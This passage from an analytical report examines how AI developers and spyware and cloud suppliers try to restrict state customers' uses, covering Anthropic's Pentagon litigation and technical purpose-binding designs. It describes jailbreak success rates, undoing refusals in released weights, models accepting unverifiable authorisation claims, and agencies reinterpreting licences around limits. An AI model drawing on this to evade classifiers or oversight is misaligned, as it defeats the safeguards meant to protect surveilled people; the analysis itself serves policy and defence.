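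The government also worried that a commander in the middle of an operation might not have time to ask Anthropic for an exception to one of its red lines, and that the company might say no. Michael told the California court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get such an exception.

The worry is harder to dismiss with language models because nobody can test their behaviour in every situation. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas later wrote in the majority opinion of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make important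 operations fail, a passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Supporters of the government distinguish between refusing to sell and selling with conditions. Joel Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, and filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that becomes essential to a mission and then keeps control over lawful military uses.

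Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It defended its two bans mainly by arguing that Claude could not safely do what they prohibited. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that in surveillance the model might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them.

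Anthropic also denied that it wanted a veto. It could not interrupt a deployed model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the Pentagon could not accept Anthropic's terms. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

"Veto" seems the wrong word for a restriction that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce. If the Pentagon had ignored it, Claude would have kept answering. But if Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the government's complaint had some basis. Requiring the Pentagon to ask Anthropic for an exception would have given the company a say over individual operations, although only within the two barred categories.

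The practical argument is much stronger for weapons than for domestic surveillance. A missile defence crew may have seconds to act, whereas an agency that wants to map a protest movement can usually wait for an answer. Approval from outside the unit is also one of the few safeguards whose use can be verified from a log, as the formal analysis of purpose suggests. A judge or an independent inspector could give that approval instead of a company, without raising the same democratic objection.

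The democratic argument also depends on voters and legislators knowing what the government does. They often know about a war, but much less often about secret surveillance. Even where the argument holds, it mainly justifies choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

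### Two rulings under two statutes

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, dissented.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
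| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information technology product |
| Whether Anthropic fits | No, because the law is aimed at covert acts and not at open disagreement over terms | Yes, because of restrictions built into Claude and doubt about whether it would perform as needed |
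| Why the government acted | To make an example of a public critic | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. One statute refers to an adversary and the other to a person, and an American company that argues about its contract is certainly a person but is hard to describe as an adversary. A developer that trains a model to refuse some tasks could also be said to "manipulate" its function in the broadest sense, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words point to other kinds of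 threat.

Lin also faulted the procedure. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth stated that none were available, but Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered them. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

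Motive decided the free speech claims in both courts, and the wording of the statutes cannot explain the courts' disagreement over it. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in force for two years, that the threat of a designation came only after the argument had become public, and that Michael had complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit judges had already said in their April order that Anthropic's refusal was the impetus for the designation (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

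Michael wrote in the memo that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when the company went to the press, which supports both readings. Lin's reading fits the government's behaviour better, because an official who believed that a supplier might sabotage the military would be unlikely to tell it two days later that a deal was close.

The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it. The letter arrived on 4 March, but Anthropic had already sued by the time it received the underlying determination on 19 March, the date given in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

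Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, built-in limits help to make a product a supply chain risk, so the better a developer can enforce its limits, the stronger the case for excluding its product. A company that hosts its own model and can block requests, as OpenAI says it does, would seem more exposed than Anthropic was. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement, but exclusion is discretionary under § 4713, so a developer in that position depends on the Pentagon's continued acceptance. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has made contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

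Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban and the ban on business with military contractors. It could not bring Claude back into Pentagon procurement, because the § 4713 designation remained. It also left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers by lawful means.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, but a divided panel and two conflicting rulings give the full court a reason to step in. The government's Ninth Circuit appeal against Lin's first order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

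A win for Anthropic would make it less dangerous for a developer to insist on a restriction but no easier to enforce one, because Anthropic is not seeking access to the prompts, the risk scores or an off switch in either lawsuit.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. If all the government's measures took effect, the company expected to lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026, which is at least ten times the maximum value of the agreement.

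Those figures are Anthropic's own estimates, though Lin noted that the government had not rebutted them. The government pointed instead to reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing in the spring. Lin gave those reports little weight because she had blocked most of the measures by then.

Some of the damage to Anthropic's business came before any court ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

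The D.C. Circuit's ruling gave contractors another reason to be careful. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. An integrator that follows this advice has a commercial reason to prefer models without restrictions like Anthropic's, even if it has no opinion on surveillance.

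A use restriction deters a client only if the client expects to lose something by breaking it. In this dispute, the developer faced a loss for keeping the restriction, even though nobody had alleged a breach. Other developers can see this, and a smaller company might not survive a similar designation long enough to win in court.

Anthropic had some bargaining power because the government still wanted its technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos around then. The NSA's surveillance under Section 702 also picks up Americans' messages, but Lin did not give the terms on which the agency received the model in the order, or say whether they included the ban on mass surveillance.

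## What happened when suppliers enforced limits on state customers

Several companies that sell spyware or cloud services to governments have suspended or dropped a customer after reports of misuse. Like Anthropic's, their contracts let a state use a versatile tool only for some purposes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not show how a supplier responds to a breach, because nobody accused the Pentagon of breaking the company's surveillance ban.

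### NSO Group and Pegasus

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that gives its operator access to almost everything on a phone. NSO licenses it to governments for use against terrorism and serious crime. But since 2016, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and other forensic laboratories have found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists, opposition politicians and human rights activists.

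NSO reported in 2021 that it had cut off five customers for misuse since 2016, which cost it more than $100 million in revenue. It later reported suspending or dropping six in 2022 and 2023. Those are sizeable numbers for a company with about 60 customers in 2021. But NSO does not name the customers, so outsiders can't tell how it discovered the misuse or whether the customers then bought spyware elsewhere.

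In October 2018 Citizen Lab reported that NSO Group's spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who was in contact with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi the next day. NSO ended its contract with Saudi Arabia but resumed working for the kingdom in 2019, with encouragement from the Israeli government, according to a 2021 New York Times investigation.

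In the other case, NSO helped alert the targets. In August 2020 one of its managers asked Cherie Blair, a lawyer advising the company, to warn Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her solicitor that somebody might have hacked their phones. A Citizen Lab researcher had independently traced the hacking, and his warning reached the solicitor the same day. NSO ended the contract, and England's High Court found that agents of the ruler or his state were responsible.

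WhatsApp went much further than NSO, although it had never sold anything to NSO's customers. In 2019 WhatsApp found that Pegasus operators had used its servers to attack about 1,400 of its users, and it sued NSO for hacking and breaching its terms of service. The court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024 and a jury awarded damages in 2025, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

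In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp users but cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million (CyberScoop, *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Hamilton refused to suspend the order while NSO appealed (MLex, *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware*, 2025).

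In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the order. A Meta security engineer said he had found 23 new accounts with technical signatures that the company associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not give details of how he had found them, because spyware companies could use them to avoid detection. Hamilton ruled in October that the evidence was too weak without those details and that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

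A developer that hosts its own model could face the same choice. To prove that an agency had used the model to profile protesters, it might have to explain how its classifiers recognised the prompts, and the agency could then write prompts that the classifiers would miss.

### Paragon and the Italian intelligence services

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli company, says it sells its spyware, Graphite, only to public bodies in states that can guarantee respect for human rights. Both of Italy's intelligence agencies, AISE (foreign) and AISI (domestic), became customers in 2023. Their licences barred them from using Graphite against journalists and human rights activists, according to *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), a report by COPASIR, the Italian parliament's intelligence committee.

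Paragon told the committee that it doesn't know whom its customers target. WhatsApp's security team saw suspicious activity in October 2024. In December it found the flaw that Graphite was exploiting and fixed it within a week. On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned the people whose phones might be infected, including seven users of Italian numbers. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of the migrant rescue group Mediterranea.

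COPASIR confirmed that the intelligence services had targeted Casarini and another founder, Giuseppe Caccia. The government had authorised the use of Graphite against Casarini in September 2024, almost five months before WhatsApp's warning. But the committee heard that the targeting complied with the licence because the services were interested in the two men's possible role in irregular immigration, not their human rights work.

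The agency was able to reinterpret the licence because the ban depended on why the agency chose a target, and it could describe the same person as an activist or as a suspected smuggler. A ban on targeting anyone who works for a registered rescue group would have been harder to get around, although it would also have protected a real smuggler who joined one.

Cancellato's case became a dispute over the audit log. Graphite's operators must sign in, and the system records every operation in a log that the customer stores but can't delete. Paragon offered a way to check whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case*, intelligence sources said the services had refused because the check would be invasive and its scope, method and results impossible to verify. The sources also said that letting a private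 foreign company do it would damage the services' standing with other intelligence services.

These objections had some merit, since a log of intelligence targets is extremely sensitive and Paragon had a commercial interest in clearing its own name. But the refusal left Paragon with no way to establish whether its customer had broken the contract.

In May 2025 committee members visited both agencies, searched the log for Cancellato's number and found no sign that either agency had targeted him. Their report also noted that Citizen Lab had not yet found traces of Graphite on his phone. Citizen Lab later found that somebody had targeted the phone with Graphite, and Italian prosecutors confirmed the hacking in March 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026).

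The prosecutors' finding doesn't prove that the log was wrong or that Italy's agencies were responsible. Paragon has customers in many countries, and its contracts let foreign customers target Italian numbers. Searching two agencies' logs could rule out only those two agencies. To find out who hacked Cancellato, somebody would have to search the separate logs kept by every Paragon customer. COPASIR's *Relazione sull’attività svolta dal 1° gennaio al 31 dicembre 2025* (2026), approved five months after the prosecutors' confirmation became public, still reported that the committee's inquiry had found no violations of the law.

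The two sides also disagree about how the contracts ended. On 6 February, ANSA (2025) relayed a Guardian report that Paragon had already ended its relationship with Italy, less than a week after WhatsApp's warning. SecurityWeek reported that a minister told parliament the following week that the intelligence services' contract was continuing. On 14 February the agencies and Paragon agreed to stop using Graphite on new targets. According to the intelligence sources, they signed a mutual termination on 12 April, with no further claims on either side. Paragon says it cancelled the contracts because Italy had rejected its proposed check.

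In June 2025 Paragon promised to cooperate with any investigation if the Italian authorities officially asked (LaPresse, 2025). Prosecutors sent formal requests through Israel, but a year later they were still waiting for answers (Violante, 2026, *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana*). A supplier can end a contract over suspected misuse without helping investigators find out what happened.

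It isn't publicly known whether the agencies replaced Graphite with another company's product. They did have other methods, and had already tapped Casarini's phone in operations that began in 2019 and 2020. The committee also asked parliament and the government to consider rules that would stop messaging companies from exposing lawful operations, possibly by having an official body check the operation before the company warns its users. Such a rule could protect legitimate investigations, but it would also weaken the system of warnings, which was the only way this case came to light.

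### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, had been using Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products, and in May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that the military had used them to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. After the August articles, it hired an outside law firm and reviewed its own business records, such as bills and internal messages. It did not read the unit's files because of its privacy commitments.

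On 25 September Microsoft announced that the review had supported parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. It disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services about seven weeks after the articles appeared. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information the company could not access. The rest of the defence ministry remained a customer.

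This shows that a supplier can confirm a suspicion without reading its customer's data. It can see from billing records that an intelligence unit has suddenly started storing thousands of terabytes, which ordinary office work can't easily explain. A developer that hosts a model could look for similar changes in volume, timing or the size of uploaded files. But Microsoft had those records all along and acted on them only after journalists told it what to look for.

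The recordings were no longer in the Netherlands when Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the country within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's handling of the data, including the transfer out of the European Union.

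### Project Nimbus and the right to withdraw

Israel had tried to prevent this kind of withdrawal in a different contract. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a deal worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to Israel's government, including its military. In October 2025 the same three publications reported that, according to leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service. A company that did so could reportedly face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract.

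The reported exceptions are narrow. Israel must not break its own law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. The contract therefore reportedly allows almost any lawful use and penalises the supplier if it changes its mind. Google has said that its usual policies apply to Nimbus and that it doesn't intend the contract for sensitive military or intelligence work. Without the full contract, outsiders can't tell which account is right about a particular use.

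According to the reporting, Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared employees, shareholders or activists might push the companies to withdraw. If the terms are as described, a supplier that learned of mass surveillance would have to choose between tolerating it and breaking its contract.

### Accounts that AI developers have closed

Developers of language models have also removed users with apparent links to a state. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had closed accounts whose users asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for protests against China in Western countries. The users claimed to be sending reports to Chinese authorities. In October 2025 the company described another user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and so track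 the travel of Uyghurs and "high-risk" people.

OpenAI discovered these uses itself because it hosts the model and can examine the prompts. That put it in a far better position than Paragon or, in the Pentagon's case, Anthropic. The prompts also described their purpose quite openly, so they were easier to recognise than a request to summarise a document.

However, closing an account is very different from confronting a government client. OpenAI had no contract with these users' employers and lost a few subscriptions at most, because they were using ordinary accounts from a country where it doesn't offer its service. It also had political reasons to publicise the cases. The cases show that a developer can detect monitoring by a rival state, but not that it would treat its own government's agencies the same way.

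Losing an account may not have hindered the users much either. The protest-monitoring tool in the earlier February report seems to have run on another company's open-weight model, so closing the accounts would have denied its programmers ChatGPT's help without disabling the tool. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later returned with a progress report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

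### Who discovers a breach

WhatsApp's lawsuit is not in the following table, because WhatsApp wasn't Pegasus's supplier.

| Supplier and customer | Limit at issue | Who found the use, and how long it took | What the supplier did | What the customer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO and Saudi Arabia | Terrorism and serious crime only | Citizen Lab, after about four months | Ended the contract in 2018 | Regained access in 2019 |
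| NSO and Dubai | Terrorism and serious crime only | NSO and a Citizen Lab researcher, within weeks | Ended the contract | Not publicly known |
| Paragon and Italy | No journalists or human rights activists | WhatsApp, almost five months after the authorisation for Casarini | Suspended use by agreement; who ended the contracts is disputed | Denied any breach; replacement not known |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | No mass surveillance of civilians | Journalists with inside sources, after about three years | Disabled some services | Moved the data, reportedly planning to use Amazon |
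| OpenAI and users linked to China | No surveillance of this kind | OpenAI, after an unpublished delay | Closed the accounts | At least one project seems to have continued with other tools |

Outsiders made the discovery in three of the five cases and contributed to it in a fourth. Only OpenAI relied entirely on its own monitoring. But outsiders probably play a smaller role than the public cases suggest, because most of the customers in NSO's counts are unnamed, and the company may have caught some through its own checks.

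Even outsiders sometimes take years to find spyware intrusions. In November 2026 the Italian press reported that forensic analysis had only recently uncovered seven intrusions from 2021 on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, the spokesperson of the rescue group Sea-Watch. Apple had not warned her, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Sea-Watch, la portavoce Linardi spiata con spyware ai tempi di Draghi* (2026). The intrusions happened before either Italian agency signed the Paragon contracts that the committee examined.

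Somebody could analyse Linardi's phone because spyware has to reach its target's device. It often does so through a company such as WhatsApp, which has its own reasons to look for attacks. When an intelligence unit asks a language model to profile protesters from files it already has, nothing happens on the protesters' phones, so a laboratory can't find the prompt there and a messaging service can't warn them. The remaining ways to detect the profiling are the developer's monitoring (if it hosts the model), the agency's own audit log, and leaks like those that exposed Unit 8200.

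### Whether withdrawal ends the practice

None of these cases shows that withdrawal ended the surveillance. Saudi Arabia got the same product back, Unit 8200 moved its recordings, and the Italian services could still tap phones. There is no public evidence on whether the surveillance continued in the Dubai case.

Withdrawal can still do some good. Moving thousands of terabytes takes planning and money, and a new supplier may offer fewer features or ask more questions. The first company also stops helping, which matters to its employees even if the people targeted notice no difference. But a language model is easier to replace than a store of recordings, because the agency's documents can stay where they are.

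Supporters of use restrictions can reply that these examples leave out every breach that the threat of withdrawal prevented. An official who knows that Microsoft disabled an intelligence unit's services may decide not to propose a similar project, and nobody outside the office will hear about it. The reported Nimbus terms support this argument, because Israel would have had little reason to negotiate protection from withdrawal if it thought that suppliers would never withdraw or would be easy to replace.

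A supplier's threat to enforce its limits is more credible when the supplier could itself be harmed by its customer's misuse. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company that sold the Predator spyware used against the journalist Thanasis Koukakis. They face up to eight years in prison (Rijtano, 2026, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*). It took Koukakis almost five years to get that ruling. An AI developer could hardly face a similar case over a model that an agency used on its own files, because the model would not have broken into anyone's phone.

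But an agency that fears losing a tool may hide how it uses it, and the threat of losing access has not stopped all misuse. In March 2025, after NSO had publicly reported dropping or suspending 11 customers, Amnesty International found that someone had targeted two Serbian investigative journalists with Pegasus. Nobody knows how many more journalists governments would have targeted if NSO had never dropped a customer.

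## Technical purpose binding and how well it works

Technical purpose binding aims to stop a barred use before it happens, whereas the spyware and cloud suppliers acted only after a misuse. Engineers can attempt this with several designs, which differ in who holds the controls. For the foreign-intelligence unit that is allowed to sort foreign documents but not to monitor people in its own country, each design blocks only some of the five routes to profiling protesters (a new task, transfer, new data, reinterpretation and renegotiation).

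### Purpose labels on data

One approach from the early 2000s labels the data and leaves the software that uses it unchanged. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) proposed a database in which each item has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. The purposes form a tree. For the intelligence unit, "any purpose" would be the root, with "foreign intelligence" and "domestic monitoring" as separate branches and "document sorting" under "foreign intelligence".

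1. A user submits a query and states its purpose.
2. The system looks up the labels on everything the query touches. An allowed purpose covers all the purposes below it on the tree. A prohibited purpose covers those below it and also those above it.
3. The system grants access only if the labels allow the stated purpose and don't prohibit it. If they do both, the prohibition wins.
4. The system rewrites the query so that items that fail the test drop out of the answer.

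Barring a purpose also bars every broader purpose that includes it, so an analyst can't get around a restriction by being vague. For example, an analyst can't open a file that bars domestic monitoring by stating "any purpose", because that includes domestic monitoring. A query with no stated purpose counts as "any purpose" and fails too. The system also checks the fields that a query uses as filters. Otherwise an analyst could filter a list of names by protest attendance and learn who was there without opening the attendance records.

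Byun and colleagues tested the labels on artificial tables of up to a million rows. Labelling every item separately doubled the size of a table with small records and slowed queries, but an index removed most of the delay. The tests measured only speed and storage. Every label allowed every purpose, so the tests could not show whether the system would stop misuse.

The weak point is relying on the stated purpose, which Byun and colleagues acknowledged "requires complete trust on the users". They considered registering each program with a purpose instead, but this doesn't work for complex programs that use data for several purposes, and a general-purpose language model is an extreme case. A follow-up paper, *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005), has the system check the stated purpose against the user's role and assignment, the time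 of day and the machine. This would let an analyst on the foreign desk claim to be sorting foreign documents, but prevent a police officer with a separate account from doing so. An analyst with the right role still passes the check, however, so the gap that Tschantz and colleagues found in such labels remains.

Later work has extended the idea without solving this problem. *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (2021) lists versions of it for five database products, each closely tied to its product and limited to stored data. Some designs reviewed in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) let a purpose belong to several branches, or add limits on who may receive data and for how long. The system in *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025) refuses access unless a policy allows it, but still takes the purpose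 from information attached to the query.

In the intelligence unit, labels would keep out new users whose roles don't fit, and new data if somebody labelled it honestly. A live feed of social media posts might never enter a labelled database. Labels wouldn't stop a new task, because the analyst would open the same documents for the same stated purpose, and the database's checks don't cover what the analyst then asks the model. The agency also writes the labels, so its administrators can change them if its lawyers reinterpret the licence.

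### A model that the developer hosts

A developer that hosts its own model controls the safeguards on it. OpenAI says it will keep its safety stack on its Pentagon models, and that it won't put them on devices in the field or supply versions without safety training. Its description doesn't include error rates for its classifiers.

Anthropic has published more about how such classifiers perform, although on a different subject. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system designed mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

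1. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about what is allowed, and use it to generate examples for training the classifiers.
2. While the model is answering a user, a cheap probe reads the model's internal activity. It screens every conversation.
3. If the probe finds something suspicious, a more powerful classifier examines the prompt and the answer together.
4. The system combines the two results and refuses the request if they indicate harm.

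The second version is much cheaper than the first and refuses fewer harmless requests. A "jailbreak" here is an attempt to trick a model past its safeguards.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of harmless queries |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts |

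*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, reports that the first version's jailbreak figures come from a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks. The second version's refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic. The conference paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the combined system needs a fortieth of the computing that the powerful classifier would need alone. Much of this reduction comes from first using the probe, which needs little computing.

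At a wrongful-refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, the million prompts in the earlier base-rate example would produce about 500 false alarms instead of nearly 10,000. But a classifier can judge instructions for making a nerve agent from the text, because they are dangerous whoever asks for them, whereas a list of the people in a discussion thread may be either foreign intelligence or domestic monitoring. There seem to be no published figures for how well a classifier can tell those two uses apart.

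Some hosted checks also come too late to block anything. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner model assesses content selected by smaller classifiers. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs it separately from the conversation to avoid slowing down answers. An analyst might therefore have the finished profile before the check flagged it.

A developer that hosted the intelligence unit's model could refuse accounts to the domestic police, notice local names and places in prompts, and keep its classifiers unchanged after the agency's lawyers reinterpreted the licence. But it would struggle to spot an analyst running a search as a favour for the police, and it couldn't tell where pasted text came from. If the developer agreed to new terms, it would adjust the classifiers to match.

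### Models narrowed by training

A developer can also build limits into the model itself, so that they go wherever the weights go.

The most common method is to train the model to refuse some requests. Anthropic tests this on subjects that include tracking and surveillance. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well overall as its predecessor, but it tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation. That could help when an analyst starts by asking for a summary and works towards a profile.

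However, the model can't check who is asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Such claims will often be true inside a security agency, which makes it hard to train a model to reject them. The card also reports that the model handled harmful requests better when the system prompt, the standing text that accompanies every conversation, included safety instructions. In an agency's product, the integrator may write that text.

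Another method, unlearning, is meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a trained model. It suits subjects that depend on specialised facts, such as how to make a toxin. But profiling protesters takes no specialised knowledge, only the ability to read, pick out names and connect them. Removing those abilities would leave the model unable to sort foreign documents well.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. If those answers cover only one task, the small model may do that task well and little else. For example, a distilled model might read a foreign document and output one of 20 subject codes. It couldn't write a profile however an analyst phrased the request, because it can output only those codes. To get profiles, the unit would need another model, and ordering one would leave a record.

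A sorter like this prevents use for new tasks more reliably than any classifier, but the agency loses the flexibility it wanted from a general-purpose model. The sorter would also work on local activists' posts if an engineer connected them, and its 20 codes might well include "protests".

People who hold a model's weights and have the skill and motive to undo refusals and unlearning have generally been able to do so. A model built for one task should hold up better because it never had most other abilities, but the agency can use a different model. No published experiment seems to have tested whether training can make a model good at foreign intelligence but bad at domestic profiling.

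### Attestation and run licences

Attestation is a way for one computer to prove to another which software it is running. Cloud companies already sell it to customers who want evidence that nobody has tampered with a machine. For a language model, it could work like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. When the agency's machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing a single line of code changes the fingerprint.
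3. A checking service sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, so nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
4. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprint is on the approved list, the service releases the key that decrypts the model's weights.

A run licence is a small file, signed by the developer, that names the model, the machines allowed to run it, and an expiry date. Once the licence expires, those machines stop loading the model. This can work on a network with no internet connection, because someone can carry each new licence into the building.

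The chip maker, the developer and the agency share control in this design. The agency keeps its prompts private, and the developer learns only that the approved software is running. Attestation would not detect an analyst in the unit who started to profile protesters, because the software would be unchanged. But it would make copying the model onto another agency's machines much harder. It could also support other designs by proving that the approved classifiers and audit log are switched on and that the software accepts only listed data sources.

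Shorter licences let a developer cut off a barred use sooner. If it issues 90-day licences and discovers a barred use on a random day, it has to wait 45 days on average for the current licence to lapse. Weekly licences would cut the average wait to three or four days, but a delayed courier could then shut down a military system. A run licence would give the developer the kind of off switch that Emil Michael feared Anthropic had, so the Pentagon would have good reason to resist it.

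Attestation has long been used commercially, but mostly to protect a machine's users from its operator or from hackers. Here the agency has the machine in its own building and may itself have a motive to cheat. Security researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several systems of this type. No security agency seems to have published a trial of run licences for a language model.

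### Functions that need two keys

A system can also require two bodies to approve a sensitive function. China has built a similar system for tracing the owners of AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, and several of them work for organisations that take part in it.

The Ministry of Public Security can match each reference number to a person. The State Information Center, a government institution, can match each number to the agents that person owns, and neither has the other's records. To trace an agent's owner, a legal authority first orders the center to hand over the number and then orders the ministry to match it to a name, so only the legal authority ever has both pieces of information.

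A hacker or a curious employee at either body therefore can't identify anyone, and a trace requires two separate orders. But He and colleagues admit that the barrier is institutional. No technical control rejects an improper order, and a state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone. Their paper was written before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and includes no measurements.

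Cryptography can make the division stricter. Engineers can split a key into three shares so that unlocking a function takes any two of them. He and his colleagues concede that this kind of scheme resists abuse better than theirs. However, somebody has to manage and replace the shares, and a legitimate search fails if too few holders are available. The state would probably also appoint the holders.

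For the intelligence unit, engineers could lock the model's connection to any database about people inside the country. Unlocking it would take one key from the unit and one from a court or an independent inspector. The lock should be on the database rather than the prompt, because software can reliably detect when someone opens a particular database, whereas detecting that a user is asking for a profile takes a classifier, which can be wrong. The lock wouldn't cover documents the unit already holds, or anything an analyst copies out after both keyholders have agreed to open the connection.

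With an independent keyholder, the agency's lawyers can't widen the licence just by reinterpreting it, even if the developer has lost interest. This arrangement offers little protection if the keyholder approves every request.

### Hosted models and handed-over weights

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because its models stay in the cloud. Anthropic's experience with its commercial models supports this. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models for all users (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Before restoring them, it also trained a new classifier to address a weakness that Amazon researchers had found. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

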